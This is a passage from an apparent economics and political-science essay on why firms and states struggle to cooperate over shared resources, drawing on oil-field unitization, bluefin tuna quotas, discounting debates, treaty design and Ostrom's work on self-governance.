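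These firms had courts to enforce their contracts and a shared interest in a more valuable field, but they still found it very hard to agree. In the seven Texas and New Mexico fields that Wiggins and Libecap studied, negotiations took four to nine years. One agreement took six years and at least 58 rounds of voting on how to divide the proceeds. In five of the seven cases, Libecap reports, the final agreement covered less land than the early negotiations had.

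The firms were arguing mainly about shares. Once one operator runs the field, nobody can tell which lease a barrel came from, so the firms have to fix their shares permanently in advance. They base the shares on the value of each lease, which depends partly on facts only its owner knows and partly on engineers' guesses about the rock between wells. In the Prentice field in Texas, according to Libecap and Wiggins, firms' estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100%, which helped delay an agreement for nine years. A firm may refuse to sign because its private estimate is higher than the public one, or because it hopes to get a better offer by waiting.

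Prudhoe Bay in Alaska took longer still. Explorers discovered the field in 1968, and more than eight years of negotiations produced two competing areas, one for oil under British Petroleum (BP) and one for gas under Atlantic Richfield (ARCO). The firms amended their agreement at least seven times in the 1980s and 1990s. Production began to fall in 1988, although plenty of oil remained, because the firms could not agree on who would pay to handle the gas that came up with it. Libecap dates effective joint control to BP's takeover of ARCO in 1999, about three decades after the discovery.

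*The Economic Evolution of Petroleum Property Rights in the United States* (Libecap and Smith, 2002) identifies mixed fields like this one as a general problem, because oil and gas prices fluctuate to different degrees. If firms cannot agree on how much gas is worth a barrel of oil, they cannot agree on shares either.

Libecap and Wiggins's comparison of jurisdictions is more informative than the record of difficult negotiations so far, which would fit several explanations. On federal land, which makes up most of Wyoming, the rules encouraged firms to sign field-wide agreements during exploration, before anyone knew which leases were good. Oklahoma allowed agreements only after firms had developed a field, but it let owners of 63% of the interests force the rest to join. Texas also allowed them only after development and required unanimity. In 1975, field-wide agreements covered 38% of Oklahoma's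 production and only 20% of Texas's, while Wyoming's share was much higher than either.

This is what one would expect if private information and the power to hold out prevent agreement. But the comparison is not a clean experiment, because the states chose their own rules. Texas had many small firms that benefited from the existing system, and they opposed compulsory agreements in the legislature as they had opposed voluntary ones in the field. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* accepts that the balance between large and small firms explains part of the difference between Texas and Oklahoma, but argues that patterns of landownership matter too. *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization* gives some independent support for the role of information. In its laboratory experiment, modeled on oil-field negotiations, imperfect information affected how people divided the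 proceeds and undermined agreements.

A rival explanation is that some firms were right to refuse. Mohan and Goorha (2011), in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, argue that no contract can cover everything that might happen in a field. Under joint operation, so many owners can then block a decision that the resource is used too little, the opposite of the tragedy of the commons. Joint operation may therefore be no better than competition. This argument is plausible for complicated fields like Prudhoe Bay, but it is a poor explanation for Slaughter, where the firms spent heavily on wells that produced nothing.

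Libecap also cites the oil record to dispute Barrett's finding that full cooperation survives only when the gains are small, since oil firms cooperated more as oil became more valuable. The two findings are compatible because a court can hold an oil firm to its contract, and the firm can sell its share of the extra oil. The states in Barrett's model have no court to enforce their agreements and cannot keep outsiders from enjoying the benefits.

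### Fish outside the 200-mile limit

A fishery close to shore resembles an oil field. In the 1970s, coastal states began to claim exclusive rights to the fish within 200 nautical miles of their coasts, which let each state regulate its own waters. At first they used this power poorly. Libecap recounts that British Columbia tried to protect its halibut by shortening the season, which fell from 65 days in 1980 to six in 1990 as fishermen bought bigger and faster boats. In 1991, Canada gave each vessel a fixed share of the catch that its owner could sell. This ended the race to catch fish, and by 1993 the season lasted 245 days. The idea of such shares had been available since 1973, but governments usually adopted it only after a stock had collapsed.

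No single government can limit the total catch on the high seas. Regional organizations of fishing states set a total catch and divide it among their members, but international law leaves the high seas open to the fleets of every country. A newcomer can join one of these organizations and demand a quota, or stay out and fish anyway.

Newcomers can greatly weaken the incentive to restore a fish stock. Suppose ten fleets each give up 4.5 to restore a stock that is then worth 100. If they share it equally, each gains 5.5. If five newcomers then claim equal shares, each of the original ten receives 6.7 and gains only 2.2. With thirteen newcomers, the original fleets would have done better to leave the stock depleted.

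Libecap chose the Atlantic bluefin tuna as the clearest case of high transaction costs. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), which manages the fish, grew from nine members in 1970 to 48 in 2008, and most of the new members were developing countries. Their share of the eastern catch rose from about 15% in 1980 to about 40% in 2008. Established fishing nations wanted quotas based on past catches, while the newcomers wanted them based on nearness to the fishery and the needs of developing countries. The fish travel so far that scientists disputed how many there were, and captains had reasons to underreport their catches. The eastern spawning stock fell from about 315,000 tonnes in 1958 to about 180,000 in 2009. In 2010, governments voted 68 to 20 against banning international trade in the fish.

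For comparison, Libecap points to the western and central Pacific, where tuna were doing better. Most of the relevant waters lie within the exclusive economic zones of Pacific island countries, which are fairly similar and have small fleets of their own. Eight of these countries jointly limit how many days vessels may fish and let license holders trade those days.

Atlantic bluefin are in better condition than when Libecap wrote. ICCAT cut the eastern bluefin quota from 22,000 tonnes for 2009 to 12,900 for 2011, and the stock recovered well enough for the quota to reach 40,570 tonnes in 2023. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main list of threatened species, moved the Atlantic bluefin from "endangered" to "least concern" in 2021, although the smaller western population remained well below its old level. In 2025, the FAO classed 87% of the assessed stocks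 of tuna and similar species as sustainably fished, compared with 64.5% of all marine stocks.

Two recent agreements add to the rules, but neither closes the high seas to new fleets. The World Trade Organization's agreement on fisheries subsidies, in force since September 2025, bars governments from subsidizing illegal fishing, fishing of overfished stocks unless the subsidy helps rebuild them, and fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. The High Seas Treaty, in force since January 2026, allows its members to create protected areas outside national waters but leaves catch limits to the regional bodies.

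### Whether the explanation is circular

A transaction-cost explanation can fit any outcome. If states fail to agree, one can conclude that the costs were greater than the gains, and if they succeed, that the costs were smaller. The reasoning is circular when the only evidence of the costs is the outcome they are supposed to explain.

Some of the theory's own defenders invite this complaint. Yarbrough and Yarbrough quote Williamson's view that flawed arrangements are "winners nonetheless" if nobody can describe a better feasible one. Libecap argues that decades of waste need not be inefficient once one counts the costs of creating property rights sooner. That may be true of a particular fishery, but as a general rule it would allow any delay to be called efficient.

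Libecap's scale of international problems has a similar weakness, because he already knew how each case had turned out when he rated it low, medium or high on the four factors. He presents the four predictions as hypotheses for future research and says there has been very little systematic testing.

Bluefin tuna is a small test of Libecap's framework, because the full extent of the stock's recovery became clear only after he had rated the case. The framework did not do very well. Libecap could reply that the costs fell, and there is some evidence for this apart from the recovery itself, since ICCAT introduced documents that track each fish from boat to buyer and placed observers on large vessels. Members may also have learned from the proposed trade ban what would happen if they did nothing. But ICCAT still has more than fifty members, and entry is still open. Libecap's claim that fishing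 rights would be stable only once the law limited entry now looks too strong.

The oil fields provide a better answer to the charge of circularity because the voting rule and the stage at which firms bargain are on record before the talks begin. A theory that ranks Wyoming, Oklahoma and Texas by their rules could therefore have been proved wrong. Testing the theory on treaties would require comparable measures, such as the spread of scientific estimates before negotiations open, the number of parties with a veto, or the share of emissions or catches that outsiders can check. Until someone collects these measures for many treaties, Libecap's framework is a useful list of places to look for trouble, but it does not predict which treaties will fail.

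### Conflict over shares and power

Another criticism is that the theory treats a conflict over shares as a technical problem. Suppose the ten states can divide the full 55 equally, with 5.5 each, or unequally, with 9 for each of five strong states and 2 for each of five weak ones. All ten prefer either division to no agreement. Even with all the facts and an excellent secretariat, they may still fail to agree, because each side is holding out for the division it prefers. Libecap would reasonably count the delay as a bargaining cost, but it is a different kind of cost from hiring inspectors, and a central body does not remove it.

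The political scientist Stephen Krasner made a related argument about international telecommunications in a 1991 article. States gained by coordinating their policies, but they had to choose among several mutually beneficial arrangements, and powerful states had more influence over the choice. Moe thinks Krasner's account still concedes too much to the theory of cooperation, since everyone in it ends up better off. In his view, political institutions often make some people worse off, because those who control them can impose terms on the rest.

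Moe rejects the usual defense that the winners could compensate the losers if the institution increases total wealth. In the theory, people need institutions because transaction costs are high, but costs that high would also prevent most such compensation. And if the winners do not need the losers' consent, they have no reason to pay them.

Libecap attributes the low transaction costs of creating the Kruger park in South Africa in 1926 partly to colonial rule, under which the indigenous population had little say over boundaries and land use. When the colonial government set up the Serengeti park in 1940, it moved people off the land, and talks about compensation were still going on when Libecap wrote. Agreement was easy to reach because some of those who would lose were not parties to it. Low transaction costs therefore do not show that an agreement is good for everyone it affects.

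Moe describes an argument by Lloyd Gruber, another political scientist, that this kind of power can also operate between states, even though a state can refuse to sign a treaty. If a few important states go ahead on their own, the others can no longer keep the previous arrangement, and they may join even though they wish the institution had never existed. Gruber's examples include Mexico joining the North American Free Trade Agreement, and Italy and Britain joining the European Monetary System.

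In the ten-state example, suppose one state gets no benefit from anyone's cuts, so its payoff without a treaty would be 0. The other nine form a treaty and impose a penalty of 5 on outsiders. The tenth state loses 5 if it stays out and 4.5 if it joins and cuts. It therefore joins, and the treaty looks unanimous even though that state would be better off with no treaty.

Moe argues that cooperation and power depend on each other, since winners have to cooperate among themselves before they can impose anything on the rest. The oil fields support this view. Small Texan firms used the power of their votes to protect a wasteful system, but they had something to protect partly because the larger firms could not find a price at which to buy them out. In practice, though, the two explanations call for different remedies. Research and inspection should help if states lack information, but they may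 do little if states disagree about shares, in which case someone has to give way or be paid.

### When states do not know who will lose

Research can make agreement harder. In the federal oil fields, firms agreed most easily during exploration, when they knew least. No firm could tell whether a simple formula for sharing the returns would favor it, so all of them could concentrate on the field's total return. Agreement became harder once drilling showed which firms had the good leases.

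The same thing can happen among states. Suppose a treaty needs the signatures of all ten states, and six will gain 10 each while four will lose 1.25 each, for a net gain of 55. If nobody knows which states will lose, each has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 1.25, so it expects to gain 5.5 and signs. If scientists identify the four losers first, those four refuse. The other six could compensate them for a total of 5, but each loser would have a reason to exaggerate its losses.

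Several formal models lead to this conclusion. Libecap summarizes one of the earliest, from 1998, in which countries cooperate as long as they are equally ignorant of what each will gain, and cooperation breaks down when new knowledge reveals the differences. This seems to contradict the first of his four predictions, that uncertainty makes agreement less likely.

The two can both be right if they concern different kinds of uncertainty. When states do not know whether restraint will do any good, they have little reason to exercise it. When they are fairly sure that it will, but do not know who will benefit most, that uncertainty can help them agree. Libecap accepted in 2007 that a group can still agree if its members are equally uncertain, and that the damage comes when some know more than others. His first prediction covers uncertainty about both the total harm and its distribution, and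 would be more accurate if it were limited to the total.

The distinction affects Libecap's advice. He recommends more research on how climate change will affect particular regions, so that governments can see what they would gain from a treaty. A government that has underestimated its own danger could then decide to join, but one that learns it has little to fear could equally decide not to take part.

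In other models in the same review, the effect of learning also depends on timing. Learning strengthens cooperation if a fixed group of countries commits first and learns later, but it may weaken cooperation if countries can join or leave in each period. An oil firm that signs during exploration remains bound even if the drilling results are disappointing. Most treaties, however, let a member withdraw after giving notice, so a state that signs before learning that it is one of the four can leave once it finds out.

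## How short time horizons weaken cooperation

Restraint costs money now, and most of its benefits come decades later. Critics often blame "short-termism" when governments delay, but the term covers three separate problems. A government may give little weight to distant harm. Its leader may expect to leave office before the benefits arrive. The government may also fear that investing now will weaken its bargaining position in later negotiations, which can deter even a very patient state.

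### How much a distant loss counts

Economists usually shrink a future loss by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 1.4% a year, a $1 loss 100 years from now counts as $1/1.014¹⁰⁰ today, or about $0.25. At 4.5%, it counts as about $0.012, roughly a twentieth as much.

These rates are close to the ones at issue in a well-known dispute. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern, in a review for the British government, called for deep and early cuts in emissions. Nordhaus objected that this conclusion depended on an unusually low discount rate. Both built their rates from the same formula:

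discount rate = *ρ* + *ηg*

Here *ρ* is the rate at which people's welfare counts for less merely because it comes later, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Stern set *ρ* at 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and *η* at 1. With growth of 1.3%, that gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus wanted a rate that matched the returns people earn on investments, and used 1.5% for *ρ* and 2 for *η*. With growth of 1.5%, that gives 4.5%.

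Better forecasts could settle the growth rate but not *ρ*, since *ρ* depends partly on what the living owe to people not yet born. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* (2024) describes the trade-off as inherently moral. In its nationwide Swedish survey, how much people valued the well-being of future generations played a large part in whether they supported costly climate policies.

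In the ten-state example, a cut costs 4.5 and brings the world 10. The cut is worth making if the benefit arrives within about 57 years at a discount rate of 1.4%, or within about 18 years at 4.5%. A high enough rate therefore removes the gain from cooperation, and states that do nothing are then not failing to coordinate, at least by their own standards. Free-riding remains a problem even at a rate of zero, because a state that cuts alone pays 4.5 for a benefit of 1.

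### When the threat of ending cooperation deters cheating

Patience also affects whether states keep their promises. Suppose the ten states decide every year whether to cut, and each year's benefits arrive in the same year. They agree that if any state abstains, all of them will stop cutting forever. A state that keeps cutting gets 5.5 every year, while one that cheats gets 9 once and nothing afterwards. If *δ* is the discount factor, the weight a state gives to a payoff one year later, it keeps its promise when

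5.5/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 9, or *δ* ≥ 3.5/9 ≈ 0.39.

This condition is easy to meet, since a discount rate of 4.5% corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.96. It is harder to meet if other states are slow to notice cheating. A state that cheats undetected for *L* years gets 9 in each year, and the condition becomes *δ*ᴸ ≥ 0.39.

| Years before the others notice | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
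| 2 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.91 |

A state that discounts at 4.5% would keep its promise even if cheating went unnoticed for 21 years. The discount rates Stern and Nordhaus argued about therefore have little effect on enforcement in this example, although they matter a great deal in deciding what is worth enforcing.

A leader's hold on office matters much more. If a leader discounts next year's payoffs at 0.97, has a 25% chance each year of losing office, and cares nothing for what happens after that, the effective discount factor is 0.97 × 0.75, or about 0.73. The threat deters this leader if the others notice cheating within two years, because 0.73² is about 0.53. It narrowly fails at three years and fails badly at five, when the figure is about 0.20. Few leaders are this indifferent to their country's future, so this is close to a worst case, but it suggests that states with insecure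 leaders have the most to gain from quick detection.

Harstad argues that compliance can be harder to secure than participation. A state that stays out of a treaty can expect the members to cut less from the start, while a state that joins and cheats benefits from their full cuts until they notice. Barrett's view that cheating is no worse a problem than leaving assumes that every state can see what the others do.

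States too impatient to keep an ambitious treaty may still be able to keep a modest one. In Harstad's version of the repeated game, where the cost of each extra tonne rises, members need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain the cuts that are best for them as a group. With a factor of 0.4, they can sustain cuts 80% as large.

### Would the others carry out the threat?

The threat to end all cooperation is hard to believe, like the threat to dissolve a treaty when one member leaves, because carrying it out also hurts the states that do so. All ten states would do better to forgive the cheater and start again. Economists call this the problem of renegotiation.

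Slantchev (2005), in *Public Goods and Institutions*, makes the same point about economic sanctions, which are often badly implemented because they hurt the countries that impose them. Those countries also have to find out when the offender is complying again, and each is tempted to leave the punishing to the others.

A shorter punishment does less harm to the states that impose it. If states have a discount factor of 0.9 and always notice cheating within a year, suspending cooperation for one year is enough to deter it, because the cheater gains 3.5 and then loses 5.5, which it values at 4.95. If they catch only half of all cheating, the expected loss falls to about 2.5, so one year is too short but two years would be enough. Even a brief suspension still hurts the punishers, so they would prefer not to carry it out.

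One solution is to let some of the punishers benefit. Suppose that in the year after a state cheats, four of the others may skip their cuts while the cheater and the remaining five make theirs. The four get 6 each, slightly more than the 5.5 they would get by forgiving at once, so they have no reason to agree to a fresh start. The cheater gets 1.5, which is 4 less than in a normal year. This loss deters cheating if the discount factor is at least 0.875. Under the same condition, the cheater accepts its punishment, since refusing would bring another year of it.

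The threat is now believable, but it requires a discount factor much higher than the original 0.39, and the leader with a factor of 0.73 would cheat even if the others noticed within a year. The arrangement is also rather unfair, because the five innocent states that keep cutting get only 1.5 each. They would prefer to forgive, so it works only if the four can refuse.

### Patient states bargain harder

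Political scientists have often concluded that states are more likely to cooperate when they care more about the future. Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that this is only partly right, because states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them.

In his model, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one. They hold out, at a cost to both, until one gives in. Then they enforce the deal by threatening to end cooperation, under a condition with the same form as the one for the ten states. Patience makes both deals easier to enforce. It also makes the better deal more valuable, because the winner enjoys it for a long time, and it makes another year of waiting seem cheaper. If the states do not settle immediately, the expected wait is

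(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]),

where *r* is the discount rate, *x* − *y* is how much better one deal is than the other for the state that prefers it, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what the two states lose each year without an agreement. As *r* falls towards zero, the wait grows without limit.

In Fearon's numerical example, winning is worth 20% more than giving in. If both leaders discount the future at 10% a year, they agree within a year about 63% of the time, and the expected wait for an agreement is one year. At a discount rate of 5% the expected wait is two years, and at 1% it is ten years.

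These figures describe the slowest equilibrium of the game, and the states settle sooner in others. The restriction to two deals is a more serious limitation, because real negotiators can usually compromise. Fearon admits that it is unclear from bargaining theory whether patience still causes delay when they can. It may cause delay if each state is trying to convince the other that it is able to wait.

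As suggestive evidence, Fearon cites a study of the 1978 Bonn economic summit, which found little sign that fear of cheating had hampered the talks, and several case studies in which the hard question was who would back down. But he points out that states have little reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they do not expect to be able to enforce. Records of serious negotiations will therefore show a lot of haggling and little fear of cheating, even if that fear prevents many other negotiations from starting.

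The model also implies that states should agree faster on short-lived arrangements. Central banks that want to support a currency for a few months have little reason to spend a year arguing over terms. This seems to be a reason to keep climate treaties short, but short treaties can discourage investment.

### Why states may wait to invest

A state that has already built wind farms can cut its emissions cheaply, so other states can ask it in negotiations to cut more than states that have built none. This is the hold-up problem that Williamson described between firms, and it gives states a reason not to invest before they negotiate.

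In a variant of the ten-state example, each state can build turbines that reduce the cost of its cut from 4.5 to zero. The turbines cost 0.8 in seven of the states and 1.2 in the other three. Each state gains 1 from its own cut, so if nobody expects a treaty, the seven build turbines and the other three do not.

Now suppose the ten states expect to negotiate after it is too late to build turbines, and to share the gains equally. Turbines would save a state 4.5, but it would keep only a tenth of this, or 0.45, so no state builds them. When they negotiate, all ten agree to cut emissions at the full cost. If they had signed a binding treaty before deciding whether to build, each would have kept the whole saving, and all ten would have built turbines.

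| | States that build | Each state gets | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 7 | 6.2 or 7 | 64.4 |
| Treaty negotiated after the time for building | 0 | 5.5 | 55 |
| Treaty signed before building | 10 | 8.8 or 9.2 | 90.8 |

Every state would be better off if they had all ruled out the late treaty talks in advance, but they have no way to bind themselves. By the time of the talks, no state has turbines, so they will all sign because doing so raises each state's payoff from 0 to 5.5.

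Harstad finds the same pattern in his model of states that emit and invest over many years. Short-term treaties can be worse than none, especially when there are many states, equipment lasts a long time or states can easily copy one another's technology. Harstad assumes that states join and comply, so the harm comes entirely from the lost investment. As evidence that negotiators think this way, he cites a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders seeking concessions said that countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already used more renewable energy. The report shows that the argument comes up in negotiations, but not that any country has invested less because of it.

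Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, studied what happens when two regions put off their negotiations. A region with a strong bargaining position has a reason to keep dirty equipment, because it will then pollute more if the talks fail, and the other region will pay more to prevent that. A region with a weak position prepares for the talks to fail, in which case it would pollute heavily and have little use for clean equipment. If each extra tonne does more damage than the last, a region also has a reason to commit itself to high emissions, because this makes further pollution more harmful to the other region, which then has to cut more.

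In their model, delay always leads to more pollution than an immediate agreement would, even after the regions have signed. A delayed treaty can also lead to more pollution than if the regions had never negotiated, but it does not always. In one symmetrical version, where damage rises in proportion to emissions, the incentives cancel out, so the regions invest as much as they would have without talks and the late treaty still reduces pollution.

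Once a government has sold tradable pollution permits for future years, cutting emissions in those years becomes more expensive for it. Beccherle and Tirole therefore advised states that cannot yet agree on an ambitious treaty to agree at least to limit such sales.

### How long a treaty should last

A longer treaty would discourage investment less, but nobody knows what the right emission limits will be in fifty years. In Harstad's model, the best treaty length is therefore shorter when the future is more uncertain and longer when hold-up is a more serious problem. A short treaty also needs tighter limits, to give states a reason to invest despite the coming talks.

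States can get some of both advantages by agreeing on strict limits that stay in force until they negotiate new ones. A state that has not invested then enters the new talks in a weak position, because it would struggle to meet the old limits. The states may plan from the start to settle on looser limits, even though an observer might think they kept promising a lot and then backing down.

In Harstad's model, states are identical and agree on terms immediately, so a longer treaty does not make them bargain harder. Fearon's argument suggests that real states would bargain longer over terms that bind them for decades, a drawback of long treaties that Harstad's calculation leaves out.

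The length of a treaty can also affect how many states join. In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Battaglini and Harstad (2012) considered states that can negotiate over emissions but not over investment. These states sign a long treaty if all the expected members take part. If one stays away, the others sign a short treaty so that they can bring the absent state in next time. They invest little because new talks are approaching, which hurts the absent state too and makes staying away less attractive.

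The effect can be large, depending on how steeply the cost of clean technology rises compared with the cost of using less energy. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula allows at most three members if the cost of technology rises five times as steeply, but twelve if it rises only 1.1 times as steeply. As technology gets cheaper still, the limit peaks at about 39 and then falls, because the members would lose so much by waiting that they would rather sign a long treaty without the absent state.

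This result can fail when states have a second clean technology that they can build quickly (Eichner and Kollenbach, 2023). States have no reason to hold back on building it before negotiations, so if it is cheap enough, a short treaty no longer hurts anyone much, and large treaties become unstable again. Solar panels take far less time to install than a nuclear plant takes to build, so cheap panels may have weakened the mechanism. They also make it cheaper to cut emissions, which may matter more than the size of the treaty.

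### Elections and changes of government

A country may delay negotiating a treaty until another country's government changes. Suppose a treaty is worth 2 to country A. Country B's present government values it at −3, but its next government would value it at 2. A would have to pay the present government at least 3 to sign, which is more than the treaty is worth to A, so A waits for the next government. Beccherle and Tirole give this as one reason why negotiations start late.

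But a leader who expects to lose office may also want a treaty because it will bind whoever comes next. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, assume that a party values public money more when it spends the money itself. It would therefore rather have its successors pay for cuts than pay for them while in office. Each government in turn has the same preference, so a treaty that starts with future cuts suits them all. Treaties can then have more members than they would if leaders were sure of staying in power. But leaders who are too short-sighted break the treaty, because the punishment comes later.

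How much this helps depends on where the pollution does harm. Suppose a government, in addition to ordinary discounting, gives all future payoffs only 80% of the weight that a consistent planner would. If a country's pollution harms each foreign country a tenth as much as it harms the country itself, then under Harstad and Kessler's formula a treaty can have eight members instead of three. But a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so a climate treaty can never have more than three members under the formula. The argument therefore suits treaties on wetlands or migratory animals much better than treaties on the climate.

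Harstad and Kessler point out that democracies are more likely than other states to sign environmental treaties, which suggests that elections do not simply prevent cooperation. But the treaties may not demand much. In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) note that most of the hundreds of environmental agreements that democracies have signed lack effective monitoring or enforcement. They suggest that governments sign such treaties partly to improve their chances of re-election.

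Studies of elections show that voters sometimes punish climate policy. Leah Stokes found in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016) that the governing party in Ontario lost 4 to 10% of the vote in places close to new wind projects. Italo Colantone and colleagues studied a ban on older, dirtier cars in Milan in *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (2024). Owners of the banned cars were 13.5 percentage points more likely than owners of similar, permitted cars to vote for the Lega, a right-wing party that had opposed the ban.

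Compensation seems to help. Car owners in Milan who received it were no more likely to switch to the Lega. In Spain, Diane Bolet and colleagues (2024) found that the governing Socialists gained votes in coal-mining areas after they negotiated the closure of the mines along with support for miners and their towns. These results suggest that the voters who punished climate policy objected mostly to bearing its cost themselves, an objection that a longer term of office would not remove. All three studies concern domestic policy, so they are only indirect evidence about treaties.

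### Experiments with people who come later

Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues (2013) tested how people treat future generations by asking groups of six to pay into a shared climate fund. Depending on the version of the experiment, members of a group that reached its target received a reward the next day, received it seven weeks later, or had the money spent on planting trees that would benefit people decades later. Every group in the tree-planting version missed the target. The seven-week delay weakened cooperation less. The difference between these two results may reflect who received the benefit as well as when.

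In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (2021), Chang, Kristensen and colleagues gave some people a 50% chance of inheriting the resource themselves. This made them more cooperative, as one would expect of leaders who might still be in office. But the effect disappeared when participants heard a recording of people chatting. After seeing this result, Chang and colleagues suggested that the sound may have made the group seem larger, and each person's chance of benefiting smaller.

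The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *Cooperating with the Future* (2014) by Oliver Hauser and colleagues. Each group of five shared a pool of 100 units, and each person could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. Later groups could not reward or punish earlier ones, so the threats that sustain cooperation in a repeated game were unavailable.

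When people decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool, even though most took a sustainable amount. If four people take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the next group gets nothing.

Hauser and colleagues then let each group vote. Each member proposed an amount, and everyone received the median, or middle, proposal. With the same five people, the median is 10, the total is 50 and the pool survives. Groups that voted this way consistently preserved the pool. The vote restrained the greedy minority and reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did.

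Voting preserved the pool only when the result bound everyone. When some members could ignore it, the pool usually ran out. A climate treaty is more like the second case, since states that do not join can keep emitting as much as they like.

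## Why the institution that would solve the problem is itself hard to create

In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, participants saved the shared pool once a binding vote set everyone's share. The experimenters created the vote and enforced it, but states have to make their own binding rules. Aggarwal and Dupont point out in *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy* that many people recommend international institutions as the remedy when states fail to cooperate, but it is unclear how those same states would set one up.

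### From Hobbes to Ostrom

One can state the circularity problem as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. States that share a commons will not restrain themselves unless an institution changes their incentives.
2. To create that institution, the same states have to cooperate, and they face the same incentives.
3. Those incentives already prevent them from cooperating on restraint.
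4. Therefore, the same incentives will also prevent them from creating the institution.

Researchers more often call the circularity problem a second-order dilemma, meaning the problem of who will provide the rules, monitoring and sanctions that would solve the original problem. "Circularity problem" is a description rather than an established name.

The argument is a familiar objection to Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes held that everyone would prefer peace to a war of all against all, but that nobody has a reason to hold back alone. He concluded that everyone should rationally agree to set up a government strong enough to keep the peace. In *Introduction to 'The Possibility of Cooperation'* (1987), the political theorist Michael Taylor replied that this remedy presupposes that people have already solved another problem of the same kind. A government needs taxes to fund its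 police, and it is unclear why a self-interested person would pay those taxes.

Taylor found that other remedies also fail to explain their own origins. Olson had explained large organizations by the private benefits they offer their members, which helps explain how an organization survives but not how it started. An organizer with outside support can get villagers to cooperate, but somebody first had to build the party or church that sent the organizer. In Taylor's view, only cooperation that arises without an enforcer is a complete solution. He devoted much of his book to showing that repeated dealings can sometimes produce such cooperation, in which case the premise that cooperation requires an enforcer is false.

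In *Contra Contractarianism*, the political scientist Robert Bates (1988) argued that economists who study institutions had explained why people would want institutions but not why anyone would supply them. Even if an institution made everyone equally better off, each person would try to enjoy it without helping to create it. Bates thought assurance games had a similar problem, because people who all want some set of rules may disagree about which set.

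Bates (2014), in *The New Institutionalism*, criticized the idea that a market's failure is enough to make people create something better. He compared creating an institution to making an investment, which requires a sacrifice now for a benefit later. If he is right, leaders who expect to lose office soon will underinvest in institutions.

*An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance* (Ostrom, 1990) starts from Bates's puzzle. Economists had one theory of how firms organize people and another of how states do. In both, one person, an entrepreneur or a ruler, keeps whatever is left after paying the others, and so has a reason to make rules, monitor people and punish offenders. No equally good theory explained how a group of equals could do this. Without monitoring, nobody can make a credible commitment to follow rules, and without such commitments there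 is little point in proposing them. Yet Ostrom knew of groups that had made rules, committed to them and monitored each other, so the conclusion of the circularity argument does not hold as a general law.

### A body that costs 1.5 per state

The central body in the ten-state example costs 15, or 1.5 per state. If it secures full cooperation, each state gets 5.5 from the cuts and pays 1.5, which leaves it with 4. Whether the states want the body depends on what they would have without it.

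| Alternative to the body | What each state gets without it | What each gets with it | Who prefers the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0 | 4 | All ten |
| The five-member treaty | 0.5 for members, 5 for outsiders | 4 | Only the five members |

If the alternative is the five-member treaty, each outsider loses 1 under the new institution and will refuse it unless the members pay it at least that much. The members can afford the total of 5, since each would pay 1 and still end up with 3 instead of 0.5. But an equal fee for all ten states won't work, because the outsiders would accept a fee of at most 0.5, and ten fees of 0.5 raise only a third of the cost. A partly successful treaty can therefore make a better institution harder to create, because some states do better under the treaty than they would under the institution.

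Even states that want the body would rather let others pay for it. If the body would run without one state's contribution, that state saves 1.5 by not paying. This is the same kind of dilemma as the original one, but the gain from not paying is less than half the 3.5 that a state gains by not cutting.

The difference in size weakens the second premise. According to Ostrom, Bates presumed that the second-order dilemma is no easier to solve than the original one, but in this example it is easier. If shirking loses a state goodwill worth 2, the state will pay its share of the body's costs, though the same loss would not make it cut its emissions. If monitoring were so expensive that each state's share came to 4, however, the temptation not to pay would be greater than the temptation not to cut.

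### Who punishes those who will not punish?

Other states may also have to punish those that refuse to fund the institution. Ostrom quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who asked why a selfish worker would shun a colleague for not joining a union. Shunning is unpleasant for the worker who does it, but all the members share the benefit. The union could reward workers who shun, but then someone has to provide the rewards. Elster called this a third-order free-rider problem, and the series of such problems has no obvious end.

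The series may not matter much if a state loses less at each step than at the one before. Suppose it loses 1.5 by funding the body, 0.2 by helping to sanction a state that doesn't pay, and 0.03 by criticizing a state that won't join in the sanctions. At some point a weak habit or a little concern for reputation outweighs the loss. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd's *Why People Punish Defectors* (2001) presents a model of this kind, in which a slight tendency to copy the majority can be enough to sustain both punishment and cooperation. The assumption that losses shrink is less plausible when the offender is a powerful state, because a small country may lose a good deal by criticizing a major trading partner.

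In some places, monitoring takes little extra effort. *Reflections on the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes about 100 fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who had been fighting over the best spots and now list the usable sites and draw lots for them each September. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, then one site west. A fisher whose turn it is to use a good site will be there in the morning to see and confront any intruder. The fishers therefore don't have to pay an inspector, although they needed more than a decade of trial and error to get the rules right. States that share an atmosphere don't have this advantage, because closing its own coal plants doesn't show a government whether others have closed theirs.

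### Who binds the enforcer?

A body strong enough to make states keep their promises may also be strong enough to change the terms. If the alternative is no treaty, each of the ten states would pay up to 5.5 to have the agreement enforced. A body that could set its own fees might therefore collect almost 55 for enforcement that costs 15, leaving the states hardly better off than with no treaty.

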